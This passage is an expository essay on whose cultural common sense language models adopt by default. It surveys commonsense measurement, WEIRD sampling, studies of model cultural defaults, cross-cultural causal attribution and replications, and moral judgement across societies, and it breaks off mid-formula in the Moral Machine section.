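# Whose Everyday Assumptions Language Models Treat as Common Sense

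## What common sense is and how a language model acquires it

Common sense is the set of beliefs and expectations that people in a group hold and assume others in the group hold too. Some of it is the same worldwide, but much of it varies. Gifts for new parents are one example. In the United States, people usually give something for the baby, such as diapers, clothes or a toy, and friends often do so at a party before the birth. Bulgarians traditionally wait until the baby has arrived, because an earlier gift is considered bad luck. In Japan, a guest may bring money in a decorated envelope sold for happy occasions. Customs can also differ within a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India to name the most common gift. Those in the north said jewelry, those in the south said bangles, and those in the east and west said clothes.

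A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce an answer whether or not the asker gives a location. But the bare question leaves out the country, whether the baby has arrived, how well the asker knows the family and what the family would think unlucky, and any definite answer fills those blanks somehow. Suppose the model recommends a pack of diapers and a soft toy for the party next week. That is good advice in Ohio and possibly an embarrassment in Sofia. What a model answers or assumes when the prompt names no society, culture or group is its default. ("Assumes" is shorthand: the answer only makes sense if certain things are true of the asker's surroundings. It implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.)

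People constantly rely on tacit assumptions, which they leave unstated because they expect listeners to supply them. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* takes an example from a classic AI test: "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." The listener works out that "it" is the trophy, since large things do not fit into small containers. The listener can do this only if both people share that premise, which makes it part of what *The Paradox of Social Interaction* calls their common ground.

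AI researchers noticed early that people seldom state common-sense assumptions. Do, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the field's definitions of common sense in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, and two of the older ones make this point. Douglas Lenat, who built the hand-written knowledge base Cyc, remarked that stating such assumptions to another person would probably confuse or insult them. Hugo Liu and Push Singh, of the ConceptNet project, observed that people typically leave such assumptions out of what they write.

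The same field long treated common sense as a single thing. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build large collections of facts, defines it as knowledge outside the encyclopedia that "virtually all humans agree on", and treats socio-cultural knowledge, which holds only within some large group, as a variation. *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020) gives that variation more weight, describing ritual, geographical and social knowledge as obvious to people from a culture but possibly unfamiliar to anyone else. Defining common sense relative to a group covers both cases, since the group can be a village or everyone alive, and its size has to be measured for each belief.

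### How much of it people share

The everyday definition of common sense, "what all sensible people know", does not help in measuring it. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from the Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab) at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that the definition is circular, because the only way to tell who is sensible is to see who has common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, avoided this circularity by making no judgment about who is sensible. They asked people whether they agreed with each of a set of claims and whether they thought most other people would agree with it.

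For a claim $i$, let $s_i$ be the share of raters who agree. Consensus is $c_i = 2\,|s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Awareness, $a_i$, is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The claim's score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

$$m_i = \sqrt{c_i \, a_i}$$

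A claim needs both consensus and awareness to count as common sense. If everyone privately believes something but thinks nobody else does, nobody can rely on it in conversation, and the score is 0. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, give the example that experience is imperative to run a country. Of 22 raters, 19 agreed and 21 expected others to agree, so consensus is 0.73, awareness is 0.95 and the score is 0.83. The saying that eighty percent of success is showing up scores much lower. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed, so consensus is 0.14, and the score could not exceed 0.38 even with perfect awareness.

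CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes a study in which 2,046 people rated 4,407 claims. Each person rated 50 claims chosen at random, so each claim received about 23 ratings. The claims came from news stories, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two AI collections of common sense, and people asked to write them, so someone had found each claim self-evident or at least plausible enough to persuade others.

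Scores varied enormously, with plain factual claims about the physical world scoring highest and abstract or subjective claims about people and society scoring lower. In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of the same ratings, facts scored on average 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. Raters also received scores, based on how often they agreed with the majority and how often they predicted its view. These scores hardly depended on age, education or political leaning, according to Penn Today, but they rose with social perceptiveness, the ability to read what others think and feel.

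Whiting and Watts used a separate measure, "pq common sense", for how many beliefs a group shares all at once: a fraction $p$ of people give the same answers on a fraction $q$ of claims. Since nobody could rate all 4,407 claims, they trained a statistical model on the 102,300 real ratings to predict the missing ones. They then searched a sample of 50 claims for the largest groups of people whose answers all matched. Ruomeng Liu (2024) reports in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of reading-group slides on the study, that about 8 percent of people share the same beliefs on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody does on half.

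The 8 percent figure is compatible with broad agreement on each claim. A quarter of 50 claims is 12 or 13. If 80 percent of people gave the most common answer to each of 12 claims, and their answers were independent, only $0.8^{12}$, or about 7 percent, would give it on all 12. Liu notes that the predicted ratings tend to overstate agreement, so actual agreement may be lower. The result does count against the idea that all sensible people share a single set of beliefs.

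A larger limit is that the raters were English-speaking residents of the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The study therefore measures disagreement within one country, and Whiting and Watts name other cultures as the next step. The same limit applies to scores for language models. When Nguyen and colleagues scored 35 models as if they were raters, 25 fell below the median human and the best beat 64.5 percent of people. Most of those models are old by now, but a high score on this measure still means agreeing with an American majority and predicting it well. The same model could rank quite differently against raters in Jakarta.

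### Where the word WEIRD comes from

Psychology has had this problem for much longer. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan objected that behavioral scientists routinely publish broad claims about human psychology after studying only people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. The acronym is a pun that reflects their argument. According to Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, Henrich and his co-authors held that the typical participant, a Western college student, is an outlier on many behavioral tasks and so a poor stand-in for people in general.

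The complaint became famous but changed rather little. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs cite an editorial written for the paper's tenth anniversary by a group that included Henrich and Norenzayan. It found that most publications still relied mostly or entirely on WEIRD samples. The acronym suggests the hypothesis that language models' default assumptions resemble the common sense of WEIRD societies. This hypothesis is coarse, because the label covers the people researchers have oversampled, and they include groups as different as Texans and Danes.

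### What could be common to everyone

Physical common sense, such as knowing that a dropped cup falls, could in principle be universal, because physical regularities hold whatever anyone believes and people everywhere can learn them by watching. But the pots, tools and foods that people handle vary from place to place, so *Global PIQA* (2025) tests physical common sense across more than 100 languages and cultures.

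Social knowledge is knowledge of what people in a particular place do. For example, people can drive on either side of the road as long as everyone uses the same one, so watching traffic in one country doesn't show which side people use in another. Similarly, people give new parents bangles in southern India but not in the north, so someone who moves has to learn the local custom. Do and colleagues found that the two features that best separated common sense from textbook knowledge in their annotations were whether people can learn it from their own experience and whether it consists only of mutual belief. People learn from experience that cups fall, whereas customs consist of mutual belief, which is roughly why only the knowledge about cups applies everywhere.

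Common sense also includes social norms, which are shared expectations about which behavior is acceptable in a given situation. Researchers usually measure norms by asking people for ratings. In the survey behind *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), 25,422 people in 90 societies judged how appropriate various behaviors are. Someone can know what people usually do without knowing the norm. For example, a newcomer may see that dinner guests always arrive half an hour late and still not know whether the host minds.

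A norm also doesn't determine what a given person would choose. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants distinguished the norm from their own preference. They were most willing to depart from the norm in scenarios set in their own country, where they often recognized what was expected and chose the personal option anyway. Some norms may still be nearly universal under this definition, but researchers would have to establish that through surveys, whereas a model builder can assume that a dropped cup falls.

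### How a model picks it up

A language model learns customs from text rather than from a list someone gives it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large collection of text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on the text so far. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After a phrase like "we brought the new parents a", the probabilities of "blanket" and "bangle" come to depend on which one followed in similar text. The resulting model, called a base model, has learned a great deal about how people live, with more influence from people who wrote more of the text.

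Learning common sense from text is awkward because, as Liu and Singh point out, writers leave out the obvious. Do and colleagues conclude that laws and encyclopedic facts appear in text more often, and more consistently, than common sense does. A model has to infer the unstated part from indirect evidence, such as what characters in stories do without comment, what surprises people, and what etiquette guides explain. It seems plausible that some customs reach the model mainly through outsiders' descriptions, in which case it would learn how those customs look to a visitor.

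Post-training is further training on how to answer users. Developers supply example answers, have people or other models rate the model's attempts, and adjust it to favor the kinds of answers that rate well. This turns a model that continues text into one that gives advice, and it can also narrow the range of its answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that many of the models they tested answered "yes" or "no" with near certainty on claims that divide humans. They suspect that post-training pushes models toward single, highly rated answers. Other experiments examine how much each stage of training contributes to a model's default assumptions.

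The prompt, the text a model receives when someone uses it, comes next. It changes only what the model bases its answer on, not the model's internal numbers. The simplest way to move a model away from its default is cultural prompting, which means telling it to answer as, or for, people of a named society.

### Three questions that studies run together

When a model gives Indonesian users American advice, at least three different things could be wrong, and they call for different remedies.

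1. What does the model assume when nobody names a society?
2. What does it know about a society that someone does name?
3. Does it use that knowledge unasked, when the conversation only hints at where the user is?

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) separates the norms a model applies by default from those it can apply when the country is named. In one of its 9,261 scenarios, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the cultural guide used in the study, a host in Indonesia sets it aside to open later. Across the scenarios, free-form advice from three open models matched the documented norm in 40 to 52 percent of cases when no country was named, and in 58 to 75 percent when the country was named. Without a named country, the advice fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United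 Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points better than the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced that gap to 7 to 9 points. Part of what looks like ignorance of Indonesian norms is therefore the model applying another country's norms by default.

A model's measured knowledge also depends on the question format. Given the country and two options, the same models picked the right one 76 to 87 percent of the time, well above their rate when they had to produce the advice themselves. A multiple-choice quiz therefore overstates how well they give advice on their own. These are small and mid-sized models, and the exact percentages may not hold for the largest ones.

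In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models act on hints about a user's country. They chose units of measurement because a correct answer makes this easier to check. In their test conversations, a user might mention buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, a French retailer, and later ask what temperature a picture shows. When asked, the models could name the user's country about 80 percent of the time after one such hint and almost always after two, but they used that country's units much less often. An instruction to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap in the larger models. Without it, the models often failed to apply their knowledge of units to the country they could identify.

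The same experiment shows that a model's defaults need not all match one country's customs. With no hints, the models mostly declined to guess a country, and when they did guess, they most often chose the United States. But they gave measurements in metric units rather than the units Americans use. A study that tests a single topic can therefore easily attribute a model's defaults to the wrong country.

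The user's language is also a hint, but it is hard to interpret. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the gap between models' answers to English questions that name the culture and their answers to local-language questions that do not. Naming the culture makes the answers more stereotyped. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tests roughly 80 models across 13 locales, asking culture-specific and culture-neutral questions in both English and the local language to separate language skill from access to local knowledge. Models generally had better access to local knowledge in the local language, but their weaker command of that language often hid the benefit. A model can therefore score poorly in a local language because it handles the language badly, even when it has the relevant knowledge.

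## How people in different societies explain causes and group things

Suppose a man shouts at a waiter. One onlooker thinks the man has a bad temper, while another points out that he has been waiting an hour for his food. The first onlooker gives a dispositional explanation, which attributes behavior to the person's character, and the second gives a situational explanation, which attributes it to circumstances and other people. Most people can see the sense in both, but they may differ in which comes to mind and how much weight they give it. If those habits vary between societies, a model that always gives the dispositional explanation reflects some people's common sense and not others'. Identifying whose it reflects requires evidence of how people actually explain behavior, and that evidence is well known but patchy.

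### Fish, newspapers and two murders

Most of this research goes back to three studies that Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng published together in 1994. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known of the three, which used cartoons. American and Chinese students watched a blue fish swimming near a group of fish. In some scenes the blue fish joined the group, and in others it swam away or the group caught up with it. The students rated how much internal and external factors seemed to influence the blue fish. Americans gave more weight to internal factors, such as the fish wanting to go its own way, and Chinese students gave more weight to external ones, such as the other fish.

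Morris and Peng also showed the students a moving circle and rectangle, and the two groups gave similar answers. The researchers concluded that both groups perceived causes in general the same way but had absorbed different beliefs about how people behave while growing up. Peng and Richard Nisbett later reported differences for physical events too, which casts some doubt on that conclusion.

In the second study, Morris and Peng compared how English-language and Chinese-language newspapers published in the United States covered two real killings there. A Chinese physics student had shot his adviser, and an American postal worker had shot his supervisor. The English-language papers focused more on the killers' characters, such as their psychological problems, while the Chinese-language papers focused more on circumstances, such as strained relationships. This study is the most directly relevant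 to language models because they learn from text like newspapers.

For the survey, Morris and Peng took 9 dispositional and 19 situational causes from the news reports and asked American and Chinese physics graduate students in the United States how important each was. The Americans gave more weight to the dispositional causes, and the Chinese students gave more to the situational ones. The Chinese students were also more likely to believe that the murders would not have happened if circumstances had been different. The Americans blamed character more for the Chinese student's crime than for the American postal worker's, while the Chinese students explained both crimes in much the same way.

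### Analytic and holistic thinking

In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) made findings like these part of a much larger theory that Westerners tend to think more analytically and East Asians more holistically. They define analytic thought as detaching an object from its context, assigning it to a category by its attributes, and using rules about the category to explain and predict what it does. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole context and explain events by the relationships between an object and its surroundings. They also tolerate contradiction, looking for a middle way between two opposing claims when an analytic thinker would want to know which one is false.

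On this account, the differences start with social life. People who must keep track of their obligations to others learn to watch their surroundings. What they watch shapes their beliefs about causes, which in turn shape the methods of reasoning they practice. Nisbett and his co-authors trace the two styles to ancient Greece and China. Aristotle, for example, said a stone falls because it has the property of "gravity", while Chinese thinkers of the time attributed events to a field of forces. Nisbett and his co-authors call their account of the origins speculative, and the modern evidence doesn't depend on it. They go beyond Morris and Peng in claiming that explaining a murder, describing a picture and sorting objects all draw on the same underlying style.

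Nisbett and Norenzayan never claimed that all thinking varies between societies. Their later review, *Culture and Cognition* (2002), describes three-month-old infants who are surprised when objects break the rules of mechanics. It also cites evidence that American students and Maya who cannot read sort plants and animals into similar species and higher groups. People everywhere can evidently use categories, and the dispute is about when they prefer to use them.

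### Panda, monkey, banana

The usual test of that preference is the triad task, in which people choose which two of three items belong together. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples*, give the example of a panda, a monkey and a banana. Pairing the panda with the monkey groups them by category, since both are animals, while pairing the monkey with the banana groups them by relationship, since monkeys eat bananas. Neither answer is wrong, so the task measures preference rather than ability.

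A single triad reveals little about how a person groups things, because anyone may happen to think of bananas as monkey food. Researchers therefore use many triads and score each person by subtracting the number of categorical pairs from the number of relational ones. On 20 triads, a person who chose 13 relational and 7 categorical pairs would score 6, and one who did the reverse would score −6. The theory predicts a higher average score in China than in the United States.

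Wang, Gao and colleagues tested this prediction with 3,535 people and confirmed it. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan before collecting data, and recruited participants through Chinese online survey platforms instead of relying on the small groups of university students common in this field. The study repeated a 2004 experiment by Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Nisbett, which tried to separate the effects of culture and language. In the original, bilingual Chinese participants grouped more relationally than European Americans even when tested in English. Language also had some effect on participants from mainland China and Taiwan, who grouped more relationally in Chinese than in English, while those from Hong Kong and Singapore answered similarly in both.

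Grouping also varies in ways unrelated to the difference between East and West. Nisbett and Norenzayan report work with speakers of Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico. English speakers can say "one candle", but Yucatec speakers say something closer to "one long thin wax", which names the material. Given a candle, a stick and a piece of wax, English speakers tend to match the candle with the stick, by shape, while Yucatec speakers tend to match it with the wax, by material. Both groups match by an attribute of the object, so the labels "analytic" and "holistic" do not help describe the difference.

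### "I am ..."

Another test asks people to complete the sentence "I am ..." repeatedly, often twenty times. Answers can be personal, such as "I am curious", or relational, such as "I am Ana's sister". In an influential theory, the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama proposed that Westerners see themselves as independent of others, while East Asians define themselves through their relationships. If they are right, Americans should list more traits, and East Asians more roles and relationships.

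*Beyond the 'east-west' dichotomy* surveyed 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found that the groups differed in which kinds of independence they favored, a pattern that a contrast between East and West did not capture. According to the paper, standard questionnaires on independence often fail to show the expected differences, and it replaced their single scale with seven dimensions. A person can, for example, rely on nobody for money and still put family wishes first when choosing a job. Counting relational answers to "I am ..." can still describe how a group of people talk about themselves, but a high count does not show that they think holistically, or even that they depend on others in general.

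### Everyone uses character

Incheol Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) reviewed the evidence and found that East Asians, like Westerners, think in terms of dispositions, though they believe a person's dispositions can change more easily. They argued against reading Morris and Peng as showing that Americans explain behavior by character and Chinese people by circumstances. The difference came mainly from East Asians' stronger belief that context is important. Choi and his colleagues therefore expected East Asians to overrate character less often than Westerners do, but only where the constraints on a person are easy to see.

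Readers tend to assume that a writer believes what an essay argues, even when they know the writer was assigned the position. In a 1998 study by Choi and Nisbett, Americans and Koreans both made this mistake, but Koreans made it less than Americans did when participants had first felt the constraint by writing an assigned essay themselves. In another experiment, participants predicted how many people would give a stranger bus fare. Koreans adjusted their predictions more than Americans did according to whether the giver had plenty of change or only enough for one ticket.

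*華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* (連, 朱 and colleagues, 2006), a Taiwanese reply to Morris and Peng, opens with a review that includes these experiments. Its title asks whether Chinese people are free of two well-known errors: overrating character in general, and overrating it most when an outsider does something bad. 連, 朱 and colleagues thought that the original survey had confused culture with other factors. Its Chinese participants were foreign students, who may notice pressure from circumstances because they live under more of it. The two murders also differed. The student killed over an academic prize, whereas the postal worker had lost his job under a supervisor whom other employees also disliked, and other postal workers had committed similar killings.

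To separate the effect of the story from that of the killer's nationality, the Taiwanese team wrote four versions in which the killer was a student or a postal worker, from Taiwan or the United States. Eighty-eight students at National Taiwan University each read one version and rated 28 possible causes from 1 to 7. In the two versions closest to the originals, they rated character higher than circumstances, 4.12 to 3.90. Ratings for character averaged 4.56 for the student's crime and 3.61 for the postal worker's, and the killer's nationality had no reliable effect on these ratings.

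Their explanation is that circumstances can hold people back as well as push them. Murdering one's teacher breaks a basic rule of Confucian ethics, so a reader who is very aware of social rules may conclude that only an unusual person would do it. Being sensitive to the situation would then make people give more dispositional explanations. The team also asked some participants to sort the causes themselves, and more than 70 percent classed three of the supposedly situational causes as dispositional. Counts of the two kinds of explanation, in people or in models, can therefore depend on who sorts them.

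The Taiwanese study had no American participants, so it cannot rule out a gap between the two countries, but it does show that Chinese-speaking students don't always favor circumstances. A second study found a similar pattern in explanations of Taiwan's 2000 presidential election. Students who had opposed the losing candidate James Soong rated his personal qualities at 69 out of 100 as causes of his defeat and circumstances at 40. His supporters' ratings were 58 and 50. Both groups rated his personal qualities higher than circumstances, but the difference was much larger among students who had opposed him.

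### Rerunning the experiments

Cao, Carstensen, Gao and Frank (2024) tested the wider theory much more broadly in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*. They chose tasks on which earlier researchers had reported differences between the two countries or between Western and East Asian samples, and reran them online with adults. The tasks included explaining a criminal's motives after reading a crime story, describing pictures from memory, judging the size of circles, looking for changes between two images, choosing from a set of stickers in which one was a different color, and grouping items such as a cow, a chicken and grass in a triad task. Five tasks showed robust differences in the predicted direction, and five showed no difference.

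Causal attribution and picture description were among the tasks that replicated. American and Chinese participants explained the crime differently, much as Morris and Peng had found, and Chinese participants paid more attention to the background when describing pictures. The sticker task, which is based on the idea that Americans prefer to stand out and so will pick the unusual color, did not replicate, as the two groups did not differ. An earlier attempt at this kind of test, *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication*, used university students and found few of the expected differences.

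Some of the same researchers then tested 225 children (after exclusions) aged 3 to 12 by video call in *Cognitive diversity in context* (Carstensen, Cao and colleagues, 2024). In one story, two children both jump into a pool but stay off a bicycle, which suggests that something is wrong with the bicycle. The experimenter then asked whether one child stayed off because she is the kind of person who gets scared or because the bicycle is dangerous.

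| Task | Measure | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining behavior | Average number of situational explanations | 0.58 | 0.82 | As predicted |
| Describing pictures | Descriptions that begin with the main object | 86% | 81% | As predicted, but small |
| Making a machine play music | Choices based on a relation between blocks | 38% | 41% | No reliable difference |
| Picking a sticker | Choices of the odd color | 61% | 76% | Opposite to prediction |

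The attribution difference also appears in childhood. But a child's country did not predict a single style across all four tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains them together. Carstensen and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of adults by Na and others, which used ten measures of how people relate to others and ten of analytic or holistic thinking. Adults who scored as holistic on one measure did not consistently do so on the rest. "Holistic" may be a fair summary of some average differences between countries without describing a trait that any one person has.

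The evidence for the theory's claims about perception is weaker. In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) tested 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. Some tasks used a large figure made of small ones, such as a big letter made of little letters. Under the theory, holistic viewers should take in the large figure more easily. Other tasks hid a simple shape inside a complicated drawing, which analytic viewers should find faster. The researchers estimated each student's style from reaction times. The countries differed, but those the theory classes as holistic or analytic did not consistently score that way.

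This study included neither the United States nor mainland China, so it cannot overturn a finding about those two. It also measured perception rather than how people explain events, and someone who spots hidden triangles quickly may still blame a murder on circumstances. It does weaken the case for extending the theory from one pair of countries to everyone else. An earlier comparison of Central Europeans and East Asians by Lacko and others found that individualism and collectivism only weakly predicted thinking style, which also casts doubt on the usual explanation for the differences. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?* reports attempts to replicate three of the older perceptual findings and describes the evidence as inconsistent, with many small samples and few replications.

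Many other psychological effects appear in different societies. Wang, Gao and colleagues repeated several standard experiments in China, including one in which people overestimate how many others share their choices, and got the usual results. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 findings with samples from 36 countries and territories and saw little difference between more and less WEIRD samples. Their project had little statistical power to detect cultural differences, so it is weak evidence that none exist. Still, researchers should not expect a randomly chosen psychological effect to differ between Americans and everyone else.

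### Priming bilinguals with another culture

Differences in thinking between people in the United States and China may not come from culture, because the countries also differ in wealth, schooling, politics and much else. Researchers tried to avoid this problem with cultural priming, in which they show people who know two cultures symbols of one and see whether their thinking shifts toward that culture's habits. Because the researchers choose at random who sees which symbols, the method should isolate the effect of culture.

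In 1997 Ying-yi Hong and two colleagues showed pictures to students in Hong Kong, who had grown up with both Chinese and British influence. Some saw Chinese images such as the Great Wall and a dragon, some saw American images such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, and some saw clouds. They then looked at one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, whether it was being chased (an external explanation) or leading (an internal one). Students who had seen the American pictures gave an average rating of 7.22, and those who had seen the Chinese pictures gave 6.28. When students explained the fish's behavior in their own words, 84 percent of those who had seen American pictures gave internal explanations, compared with 52 percent of those who had seen Chinese ones.

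Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, tried to reproduce this effect in six preregistered experiments with 2,671 people in all, and failed every time. They varied features that might have hidden an effect. They used both the original pictures and newer ones, tested students and older adults, and ran one experiment only in English and another only in Chinese. They also made the leading fish stand out more, since earlier work suggested that priming needs a clear contrast between individual and group. Across the six experiments, the difference between the Chinese and Western pictures was 0.035 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one expected. In the original study, it was 0.38 in the expected direction.

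Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales doubt that the original finding was a fluke, because other researchers had since reported priming effects in Hong Kong. They think it more likely that Hong Kong has changed since 1997, and point to the decline in Chinese identity there. This is possible, but they admit it is speculative, and their experiment with people over 30, many of whom grew up under British rule, also found no priming effect.

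The 2025 study by Wang, Wang and colleagues found the opposite. American pictures led 107 Hong Kong students to give more internal explanations of the fish's behavior than Chinese pictures did, a difference of 1.48 standard deviations. The researchers found a similar, somewhat smaller effect in 272 students from mainland China, but none in older mainland adults, who had grown up with little exposure to the West. This pattern makes sense if priming works only on people who know both cultures. But the researchers did not preregister the study, and an effect nearly four times the original size in a small sample is hard to reconcile with six null results from much larger ones. For Hong Kong, the preregistered experiments deserve more weight, and even if priming sometimes works, nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

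### Differences firm enough to use with models

Two of these findings are solid enough to compare models against. When explaining social behavior, Americans give character more weight relative to circumstances than people in China do. When choosing which two of three items go together, Chinese participants pair items by relationship more often than Americans do. Both findings have been replicated with new participants, and both can be tested in words alone, so researchers can give models the same questions. Experiments on models have used both, including versions in English and Chinese. The picture-description difference is also fairly well supported, but it was small in children and concerns what people notice in a scene, which makes it less useful for testing a model that reads text.

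Even these two differences are between averages and don't describe how Chinese or American people think. The Taiwanese students put character first, and changing the story moved their ratings by almost a full point. In Hong Kong, students who saw only neutral pictures averaged 6.74 on the fish scale in 1997 and 8.73 in the first replication, which used a redrawn fish. A model's score of 8 therefore can't be interpreted by itself. Researchers need human answers to the same items, preferably recent ones from both countries. They should also score dispositional and situational explanations separately, because a person can rate both highly.

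If a model's explanations of behavior emphasize character when the prompt is in English and circumstances when it is in Chinese, that may match the difference between American and Chinese respondents, or between American and Chinese newspapers. It would not show that the model behaves like a bilingual person, because the evidence that bilinguals switch their explanations is weak. There is better evidence on grouping from the 2004 triad experiment, where the test language affected the choices of some bilinguals but not of others.

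The results also don't justify dividing the world into analytic thinkers in the West and holistic thinkers everywhere else. A model whose triad answers resemble those of Americans may be a poor match for people in Shanghai, but we would need data from Accra and São Paulo to know how well it matches people there.

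## How moral judgement and everyday norms differ between societies

People often explain behavior in order to judge it. If a traveler takes someone else's suitcase from the airport carousel, most Americans would want to know whether he mistook it for his own before blaming him. Psychologists have widely assumed that people everywhere reason this way, but nearly all their evidence came from large industrialized societies.

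Societies could all accept the mistake about the suitcase as an excuse but give it different weight, which is a difference of degree, or some could not accept it at all, which is a difference in kind. If a language model's defaults come mostly from one society, differences of degree would make its verdicts too harsh or too lenient for users from other societies, and differences in kind would make it offer excuses that those users do not recognize.

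### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested the assumption with 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were traditional small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Western, in the city of Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa.

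Each participant heard four short stories, in which someone hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In one story he acted deliberately, and in another by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for his own. The other two did not state his intention. One gave him a motive, such as seeing expensive things in the bag, and the other gave him a reason not to bother, such as seeing that it held nothing of value. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him. Motives affected the ratings about as much as stated intentions did, so the researchers pooled the two into "high intent" and "low intent".

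Across all ten societies, the odds of a verdict one step harsher on the five-point scale were 5 times as high when intent was high. If an accident had a 50 percent chance of being judged at least "bad", the same act done on purpose would have odds of 5 to 1, or about an 83 percent chance. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, which is barely distinguishable from no effect.

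Societies differed widely around these averages. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect in Yasawa or among the Himba. For theft and poisoning, it counted heavily in the two Western places but little or not at all among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. Societies disagreed most about how much intent mattered for theft, and hardly at all about how much it mattered for the food taboo. One might have expected the most disagreement about the taboo, because earlier research had suggested that people care less about intent when an act offends against purity than when it harms someone.

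In a second set of stories, the researchers asked about a man who hits someone on purpose but has an excuse.

| Reason for the blow | How people judged it |
|---|---|
| The other person was attacking him | A strong excuse in virtually every society, and praiseworthy in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa |
| He needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire | A strong excuse in virtually every society, and praiseworthy in Storozhnitsa |
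| He thought he was breaking up a fight, but the others were playing | A strong excuse in some societies, including the two Western ones, and none in Yasawa |
| He had a history of mental illness | A strong excuse in some societies, including the two Western ones, and none in Yasawa |
| He believed that hitting weak people toughens them | No excuse anywhere |

Barrett and colleagues reject a strong version of the usual assumption, that intentions play much the same role in moral judgement everywhere. Their results support a weaker version, since people in all ten societies took some reasons for acting into account. The researchers suggest that rules about intent may have grown more elaborate in large societies, where third parties often have to settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence, but their study could not test this. They also cite differences between and within large societies.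 In one earlier study, Japanese city dwellers gave intentions less weight than American city dwellers did, and in another, American Christians gave them more weight than American Jews did.

### Did everyone answer the same question?

In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that "bad", "on purpose" and "punish" have close enough equivalents in every language to compare the ratings as numbers. The Yasawans had given much the same mild rating to all four wrongs, deliberate or not. Sperber thought it more plausible that they considered pointing to the middle of the scale the proper way to answer. He also noted that the theft story involves strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another, and earlier fieldwork had found that they consider it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow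 villagers.

Clark Barrett granted in the comments that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, but defended the study as a first measurement that others could later explain. An experienced ethnographer at each site had helped to design and translate the stories. Barrett added that when people called an act very bad, they also wanted it punished and expected it to ruin the person's reputation, which suggests that they were making moral judgments. Thom Scott-Phillips, another commenter, asked whether Barrett's concession was consistent with the paper, which reports variation in moral judgment itself and not merely in answers to questions.

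Sperber's criticism is a fair warning against comparing exact scores, but the stories about excuses count against his explanation of the Yasawan answers. Yasawans judged a blow more leniently when the man was defending himself or trying to reach the fire bucket, so they did not simply point to the middle every time. A bystander could see both excuses. A mistake or an illness is a fact about someone's mind, and Yasawa lies in a region where, in some contexts, people consider it improper to speculate about others' reasons. Such a norm would explain why Yasawans accepted some excuses and not others. It would also mean that the study measured what people consider proper to say about a wrongdoer, which may differ from what they think.

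### Millions of choices about a runaway car

The largest body of data on moral choices comes from an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.6 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. In each round, a self-driving car is about to crash and the player decides who should die. In one example, the car can either hit three elderly people who are crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy.

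A session had 13 rounds, and the game varied nine factors at random: whether the victims were human or animal, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low status, passengers or pedestrians, crossing legally or not, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The random variation allowed the researchers to estimate each preference separately. For a factor with two values $a$ and $b$, they calculated

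$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid a) - P(\text{spared} \mid b),$$

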